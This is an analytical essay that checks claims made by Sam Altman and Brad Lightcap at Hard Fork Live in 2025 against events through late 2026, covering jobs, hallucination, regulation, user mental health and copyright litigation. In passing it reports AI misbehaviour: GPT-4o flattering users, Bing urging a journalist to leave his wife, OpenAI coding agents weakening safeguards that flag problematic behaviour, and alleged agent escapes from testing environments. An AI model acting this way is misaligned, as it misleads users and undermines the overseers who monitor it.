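A host who used o3 a lot called it "a crafty, shifty assistant" that sometimes made things up, and said newer models seemed no better and perhaps worse. Altman agreed that this problem, known as hallucination, "did get a little bit worse" from o1, the earlier reasoning model, to o3. He said OpenAI had still been learning how to align reasoning models, and promised that the next version would be much better.

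"A little bit" understated the increase. PersonQA, one of OpenAI's own tests, consists of questions about publicly available facts concerning people. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the company's results, in which o1 hallucinated on 16 percent of the test and o3 on 33 percent. o3 also answered more questions correctly, 59 percent against 47, so it may have attempted questions that o1 declined. Willison doubted that a single internal test justified the many headlines about it. But a greater tendency to guess is still a defect in an assistant that drafts someone's email overnight.

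### "We have no evidence of this"

When the hosts raised Amodei's forecast about entry-level white-collar jobs, Lightcap rejected it. "We have no evidence of this," he said, adding that Amodei was a scientist who he hoped would take an evidence-based approach. Lightcap said OpenAI worked with "every business under the sun" and had not yet seen companies replacing entry-level workers wholesale.

That may have been a fair account of June 2025, but it is weak evidence against a forecast that was four weeks old and whose earliest date was eleven months away. Amodei had also expected employers to stop filling vacancies before they began replacing people. The first sign would therefore be fewer openings for graduates, which Lightcap could miss if he was looking for workers who had lost their jobs to AI. The Times's news report, which The Star republished as *Takeaways from Hard Fork's interview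 with OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2025), mentioned signs that some employers might already be using AI for entry-level work instead of hiring young graduates. It was reasonable for Lightcap to ask for evidence, but the lack of it is more a reason to be less confident in the forecast than a reason to think it wrong.

Lightcap also pointed out that about 40 percent of people worked in agriculture in 1900 and 2 percent do today. On those figures, farming's share of employment halved about every 29 years on average, slowly enough for many farmers' children to find other work before the farm jobs disappeared. Amodei was predicting a halving within five years. Farming is good evidence that an economy can replace nearly all of its old jobs, but not that it can do so at the pace Amodei predicted.

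His other example was Microsoft Excel, which he called "probably" the greatest job displacer of the twentieth century. He thought anyone who had worried about it beforehand would look foolish now. But Excel took over calculation and left people to decide what to calculate and what to do with the answer. Amodei expected AI agents to take over much of that work too.

One of the hosts brought up listeners who had written in to say they had just lost their jobs as junior coders. The host said others would lose their jobs too if o3 became as good as Altman hoped. Altman said that whole categories of jobs might go, that there would be "real pain", and that he expected the change to come faster than earlier technological changes. But he thought the bigger story would be a shortage of workers, because "the world wants way more code than can get written right now". He said companies that had expected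 to need fewer coders were already finding that they needed more, and described one that would make "100 times as much product with 10 times as much people" and earn 30 times as much money, even with lower prices.

Altman was plainly improvising these numbers, but they are consistent, and they show that his optimism depends on how many more units the company sells. If 10 times the people make 100 times the product, each worker produces 10 times as much as before. If 100 times the product brings in 30 times the revenue, each unit sells for 30% of the old price. The number of workers equals units sold divided by output per worker, so it grows only if the company sells more than 10 times as many units. The table keeps Altman's productivity and price and changes only the number of units sold.

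| Units sold, compared with before | Workers | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10 times | Unchanged | 3 times |
| 5 times | Half | 1.5 times |

In the last row, the company is thriving with half as many workers. It sells five times as much and earns 50% more.

The result depends on how much more people buy when something gets cheaper, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. For lower prices alone to produce Altman's hundredfold sales, the elasticity would have to be about 3.8 (the logarithm of 100 divided by the logarithm of 1/0.3). Keeping the old headcount would take an elasticity of about 1.9. If competition forced the company to pass on more of its savings and the price fell to a tenth of its old level, an elasticity of 1 would be enough to keep that headcount.

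Software might meet that test, because cheaper code makes many more projects worth paying for. Amodei's forecast also covered finance, law and consulting, where demand may respond less to price. A company that needs one audit a year will not buy ten because audits have become cheaper. Altman was also describing a single company, which can multiply its sales by taking customers from its rivals. An entire industry cannot grow that way, and overall employment depends on the industry rather than on any one company.

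Altman had already made this argument in June 2023, when he told an audience in India that making every software developer three times as efficient would not come close to meeting the world's demand for software (Fortune, 2023). He was less sure in March 2025, when Ben Thompson asked him in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* whether companies should still be hiring software engineers. He said each engineer would do much more "for a while", and then "maybe we do need less software engineers" (last row of the table). He did not mention that possibility on stage three months later.

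Altman claimed more broadly that human demand is limitless. He said people always want more things and play "increasingly silly status games", and that their ancestors would not have recognised podcasting as a job. He may well be right about demand, but people could want ever more goods and services without ever more human labour being needed to provide them. His 2023 reply to Marcus had the same gap. Lightcap's one-person company is the extreme case, where output per worker rises so much that even huge growth in sales would probably not preserve the old number of jobs. Podcasting supports Altman's argument better than code does, because the audience partly wants the people themselves.

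Altman's reply to Amodei on timing was stronger. He said society has inertia, "a lot of mass", so jobs would not vanish that quickly even if the technology were ready. Timing is the weakest point of Amodei's forecast, but inertia also slows retraining and the creation of new kinds of business, and it delays job losses without preventing them. Altman also overstated the forecast. He spoke of "half the jobs" disappearing, when Amodei had meant half of entry-level white-collar jobs, a much smaller number.

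Altman thought entry-level workers would do best because they were the most fluent with AI tools. Lightcap agreed, and said companies worried less about their newest employees than about someone who had spent 30 years doing a job in a routine way and saw no reason to use AI. His view deserves some weight because he deals with OpenAI's business customers. But it is mostly about which workers are at risk, not how many. He was also comparing young people who use AI with older people who don't, whereas Amodei worried that a firm would use AI and hire no young people at all.

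### "What changed?"

Roose asked Altman what had changed his position on regulation. He said Altman had told Congress two years earlier that AI needed more regulation, but had since supported a light-touch approach and federal preemption of state laws, a version of which was in the Republican budget bill. Roose wondered if the rules that lawmakers were drafting had put Altman off the idea.

"No, I still think we need some regulation," Altman said. He said a patchwork of state laws would be "a real mess" and make it very difficult to offer services. He had also become jaded, though he said that was not quite the right word, about whether policymakers could keep up with the technology. If they spent three years writing something very detailed, AI would have changed before they finished. But he said "we clearly need something" as systems became powerful. He wanted a framework for "the really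 risky capabilities" that could adapt, rather than a law meant to last a hundred years. He could not imagine society deciding to do without such a framework.

Altman still wanted rules based on what models can do, which Platformer left out when it summarised his answer as a view that AI was evolving too fast for policymakers to regulate effectively. His wish for flexibility was not new, since he had asked for adaptable rules in his written testimony in 2023. This time he did not mention a licence, an agency, tests before release or outside audits. He also did not say which capabilities were risky, though he had given senators two examples in 2023.

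His reason does not quite support the change. A slow, detailed statute is a bad way to govern a fast-changing technology, as he said on stage. But his 2023 proposal already addressed that problem, because the agency he wanted could revise its standards without a new act of Congress. He may also have lost faith in agencies, but he did not say so. If three years is too long to wait for a law, the budget bill's ten-year moratorium on state laws was hard to defend without federal rules to replace them. The hosts did not ask him whether he supported a moratorium of that length.

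Altman had given a different explanation in March. He told Stratechery that safety testing for the most advanced models was still good policy, but that most of the world seemed to disagree and he did not expect to get it. He found that "a little bit scary" but said it would probably be fine. His June explanation was that governments could not write such rules fast enough, rather than that they did not want them. Both explanations could be true, but in June he was criticizing the people he had once asked to act, rather than advocating a policy he no longer expected to win.

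Altman was warmer about President Trump. "I think he really gets it," he said. The audience laughed, which he had not expected. He praised Trump's grasp of AI's economic and geopolitical importance and credited him with making it easier to get permits for data centres and the power plants to run them. OpenAI stood to gain directly from this. The Star noted that in January Altman had stood behind Trump at the White House as Trump announced Stargate, a $100 billion infrastructure project backed by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle.

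Nobody on stage mentioned human extinction, so the interview does not show whether Altman still held the view he had signed on to in May 2023.

### Chatbots and fragile users

The hosts did ask about a current danger, the effect of chatbots on users' mental health. Earlier that year OpenAI had changed GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after it became too eager to flatter and agree with users. Journalists had since reported that chatbots had led some people into conspiracy theories or apparent mystical experiences. Altman said OpenAI tried to cut such conversations off or suggest another way of thinking, and to direct people in crisis to professional help or their families. He said earlier technology companies had reacted too slowly to the psychological effects of their products, and he did not want to repeat their mistakes.

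A host suggested a plain warning that ChatGPT is not God. Altman replied that users would get messages like that from the model, and that some then complained to OpenAI or changed their settings to stop them. He admitted that OpenAI did not yet know how to make a warning reach people "on the edge of a psychotic break". By his account, hundreds of millions of people talked to ChatGPT each day.

Lightcap argued that the good cases probably outweighed the bad because there were so many of them. He said people had repaired their marriages with ChatGPT's help, or found something they could confide in that did not cost a thousand dollars an hour. A man he met while surfing in Costa Rica had cried as he described learning from ChatGPT how to talk to his wife. Roose said that made them even, as he had once received messages from Microsoft's Bing, which used an OpenAI model, urging him to leave his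 own wife.

Lightcap may be right about the number of conversations, though he gave no figures. But counting conversations gives a saved marriage and a psychotic break equal weight, and it does not show what OpenAI should do about the psychotic break. Altman told the Hard Fork hosts that most people understood the difference between a chatbot and a friend better than he had feared, but he still had "a lot of concerns" about the deep relationships people would form with AI.

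## July 2025 to December 2026: how their claims held up

### AI research and the takeoff

On stage, Altman had promised models capable of meaningful science and AI research. That October, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he told the economist Tyler Cowen that GPT-5, released in August, had given the first "glimmer of AI doing new science". He called the examples "very tiny things" and saw a chance that GPT-6 would "really do it". OpenAI also published case studies in which GPT-5 helped experts, in some cases to reach new results. Because the company chose the cases, they show the model at its best but not how often it performed that well.

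OpenAI has better data on how well AI can do AI research, the ability that matters most to a takeoff. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, measures how its researchers use coding agents. The table gives the share of tasks that agents finished without human help, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
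|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they assign, so the rise does not measure capability alone. If researchers had learned which tasks agents do well and kept the others for themselves, the success rate would rise with no change in the model. Changes in what they assign could also lower the rate, since people tend to give harder work to an assistant they trust.

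Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A research project needs many tasks to go right. If agents succeed at each task 46 percent of the time and failures are independent, they would complete five in a row without help about 2 percent of the time. People still have to coordinate the project, though each of them can get much more done.

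So Altman was right that models would do useful AI research. The figures are weaker evidence of a takeoff, because two readings seven months apart can show progress but not whether it is speeding up. Altman himself has been casual about when the takeoff began. He announced it in June 2025, but in late April 2026, when Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, joked that the singularity had started on 1 January, Altman did not dispute the date. "It does feel like we are somehow in the takeoff," he replied in *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026). This was banter, but he did give a reason for the later date, saying that models had crossed some threshold around the turn of the year, especially in coding.

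He had also become more willing to let AI act for him. In 2025 he did not want o3 taking actions while he slept. By the time he met Collison, he had used OpenClaw, an agent program that can operate other software, to automate his house and deal with his messages. His earlier caution still looks sensible. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

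### Hallucination

Altman had told the hosts that the next version would make things up much less than o3 did, and by OpenAI's own tests he was right. OpenAI reported in GPT-5's system card, which describes the model's safety testing, that the reasoning version's rate of false claims was 65 percent lower than o3's and that it gave 78 percent fewer answers containing a major factual error.

Those results are not comparable with the PersonQA scores that had made o3 look bad. PersonQA tests what a model remembers about people, whereas OpenAI based these results on typical ChatGPT requests and let the model search the web, which reduces its need to guess. These results are probably a better guide to what an ordinary user would notice, but they are less informative about what happens when the search finds nothing. OpenAI still warned scientists that GPT-5 could invent plausible citations and proofs.

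### Jobs

Lightcap had asked for evidence that AI was replacing entry-level workers, and some appeared two months later. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI and tracked employment by age from late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, employment fell 13 percent relative to less exposed work, even after controlling for firm-wide changes. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

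The records end in July 2025, so most of this decline had already happened when Lightcap said "we have no evidence" in June. He may have been honestly describing what OpenAI's customers told him.

The study is stronger evidence against Altman's claim that entry-level workers would do best, since they did worst. Employment of the youngest software developers had fallen nearly 20 percent from its late 2022 peak when Altman was saying that companies had discovered they needed more coders. His statement could still be true if the companies wanted experienced coders.

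Besides AI, possible causes include higher interest rates and technology firms' overhiring during the pandemic. Comparing workers within the same firm controls for shocks that affect them all equally, but not for shocks that lead managers to cut junior posts first. Yale's Budget Lab, a policy research centre, looked at the whole labour market that October and found no discernible disruption since ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations had not changed much faster than it did after personal computers or the internet arrived. The two findings are compatible because recent graduates in a few occupations are too small a group to affect the national figures much.

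The Stanford result matches Amodei's forecast in direction and age group, but it is far short of the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. The earliest date in his forecast, May 2026, passed without unemployment of 10 to 20 percent, and the latest is May 2030. He repeated the warning on CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025, still with a window of one to five years, which moved the deadline back by about six months. If he keeps moving it, the forecast will be impossible to test.

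Altman's emphasis has shifted more. At Hard Fork Live he talked mainly about a shortage of workers. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Theo Von that AI was irreversibly changing the nature of work, and he agreed with almost all of Von's doubts while offering a hopeful vision, according to Fortune (2025). In October, on Conversations with Tyler, Cowen guessed that billion-dollar companies run by two or three people with AI were about two and a half years away. Altman agreed and thought AI might be capable of it sooner, but said people would take much longer to trust it, repeating his argument about society's inertia. He also put a "significant probability" on the social contract having to "change significantly".

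In his conversation with Collison, he weakened the argument from code. He still thought the world needed far more code than people were writing, but added that "there may be no other domain that is quite like coding." If so, the demand for code tells us little about law or accounting.

Altman also told Collison that demand for AI rises more than proportionally as its price falls, an elasticity above 1. That is good for companies selling AI, but an accounting firm can buy ten times as much AI without hiring another accountant. Altman said he would like OpenAI to have twice as many employees in five years, which is consistent with his theory.

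EconoTimes reported that the median OpenAI researcher, asked a hypothetical survey question, would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount to keep its coding agents. But the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days, which would pay for several junior analysts. Few offices use AI as heavily as OpenAI does, and prices may fall, but at that rate AI would be too expensive to replace some workers for a while.

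In April 2026, Lightcap moved from chief operating officer of OpenAI to special projects, including a joint venture with private equity firms to sell software to businesses, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI COO Shifts Out of Role, AGI CEO Taking Medical Leave* (2026). On 11 August he announced that he was leaving the company, according to Forlini (2026) in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*. He said he would start something new but didn't say what it was.

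### Regulation

On 1 July 2025, a week after the taping, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the budget bill. In December, President Trump issued an executive order in which he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for a proposal for a national law. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so preemption still depended on Congress or the courts.

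OpenAI refined its position in *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), which considers two futures. If AI proves to be a normal technology, existing law should mostly be enough, and developers should not face fifty different sets of state rules. If superintelligence arrives at a speed humanity has never seen, typical regulation would not achieve much, and companies would have to work closely with the executive branches and safety institutes of several countries, particularly on bioterrorism and on AI that improves itself. Neither future leaves much for a legislature to do. OpenAI kept the 2023 call for international cooperation but dropped the inspectors who were to enforce it.

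On 6 April 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for superintelligence. Altman said at the launch discussion, "We believe we are very close now" (OpenAI, *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI*, 2026). The ideas under discussion included new tax models, help for workers changing jobs, and benefits that move with people between employers. These ideas are more ambitious than the unemployment insurance and adjustment assistance OpenAI was studying in 2023, and they are odd priorities for a company that expects mainly a labour shortage.

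On safety, Altman said the field had once assumed there would be very few AIs, so the world would be fine if their makers aligned them. He now expected many, including open-source models good at finding security holes. He also thought someone would eventually use a model to develop a pathogen, whatever limits the leading companies put on theirs. Society would therefore need its own defences, such as AI that repairs software, systems that detect outbreaks, and treatments ready for rapid use. He thought companies were still responsible for building safe systems.

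This is a better argument against relying on licences than the one Altman gave on stage. A licence controls only the developers who need one, and revoking it is too late once anyone can download a dangerous capability. But Altman also told the OpenAI audience that leading developers get "a time advantage" over the rest, during which they can give trusted defenders access first. A licensing agency could help by making sure no leading company skipped that step.

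At the launch, OpenAI researcher Adrien Ecoffet described another proposal, a shared database of AI incidents and near misses that would let companies learn from each other's mistakes. It was modelled on the one in aviation. But aviation is an awkward model for opponents of prior approval, because regulators certify an airliner before it carries passengers.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in September. He called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). His post appeared at about the same time as a company post about using AI to speed up its own research. His views were closer to OpenAI's position in May 2023 than Altman's remarks on stage had been. The company had then suggested an agreed limit on how fast frontier AI could improve. But Pachocki's call does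 not bind OpenAI, and a voluntary slowdown is hard to sustain if one rival declines to join.

In 2023 Altman raised with senators the danger that a model might escape its developer's control. By November California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state, its agents escaped testing environments. The state wants a court to order safeguards, EconoTimes reported. A licence required only for release would not have covered agents still being tested, but a licence to build them might have, and Altman's 2023 proposal left room for one. OpenAI recently made a milder request, that AI laboratories publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up the development of its successors.

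### The lawsuit

Altman had objected on stage to saving chats that users wanted deleted, and he got part of what he wanted. Wang ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve new chats as of 26 September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved. In November she ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant to the case, but Stein upheld the order in January 2026. For the users whose chats were included, this went further than the preservation order Altman had complained about, under which the chats stayed at OpenAI.

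OpenAI then used the chats itself, in a brief filed on 23 October. Its expert found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' account of the brief, *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). This supports OpenAI's old claim that regurgitation is rare, although the count comes from OpenAI's side and a close paraphrase can also replace an article. The count does not settle whether OpenAI was allowed to copy the articles for training.

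In their reply, the publishers argue that neither training nor retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot looks up articles and uses them to write its answer, is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). Retrieval also undoes much of Altman's reassurance to Klobuchar in 2023 that GPT-4 was a poor source of recent news.

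Two other judges had ruled on AI training in the week of the taping. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that its collection of pirated copies was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had made the wrong arguments, and accused Alsup of "brushing aside" the harm to their market, Platformer reported. Under the theory lawyers call market dilution, a model can harm a market by flooding it with competing work, even without copying any single piece. This may matter more to the Times than 24 verbatim outputs do. Several of the outside briefs in the OpenAI case argue against the theory, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

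OpenAI's supporters include the American government, which told Stein that training on copyrighted texts should not expose developers to broad liability (Law360, *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). Lehane had asked the White House for this kind of intervention in March 2025.

In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide the fair use question without a trial, and on 6 November he accepted 56 outside briefs (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). He had not ruled by mid-November, nearly three years after the Times sued.

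### Fragile users

Altman had told the hosts that people understood the difference between a chatbot and a friend better than he had feared. About six weeks later, OpenAI replaced its older models with GPT-5, and some users were so upset that the company brought the old ones back. According to Platformer, OpenAI began to publicly acknowledge that people had formed powerful emotional attachments to the older models. Lightcap had argued from the volume of conversations that the good ones outweighed the bad, but at that volume even rare harms affect many people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. Altman had just put ChatGPT's weekly audience at 800 million, so those percentages equal about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.
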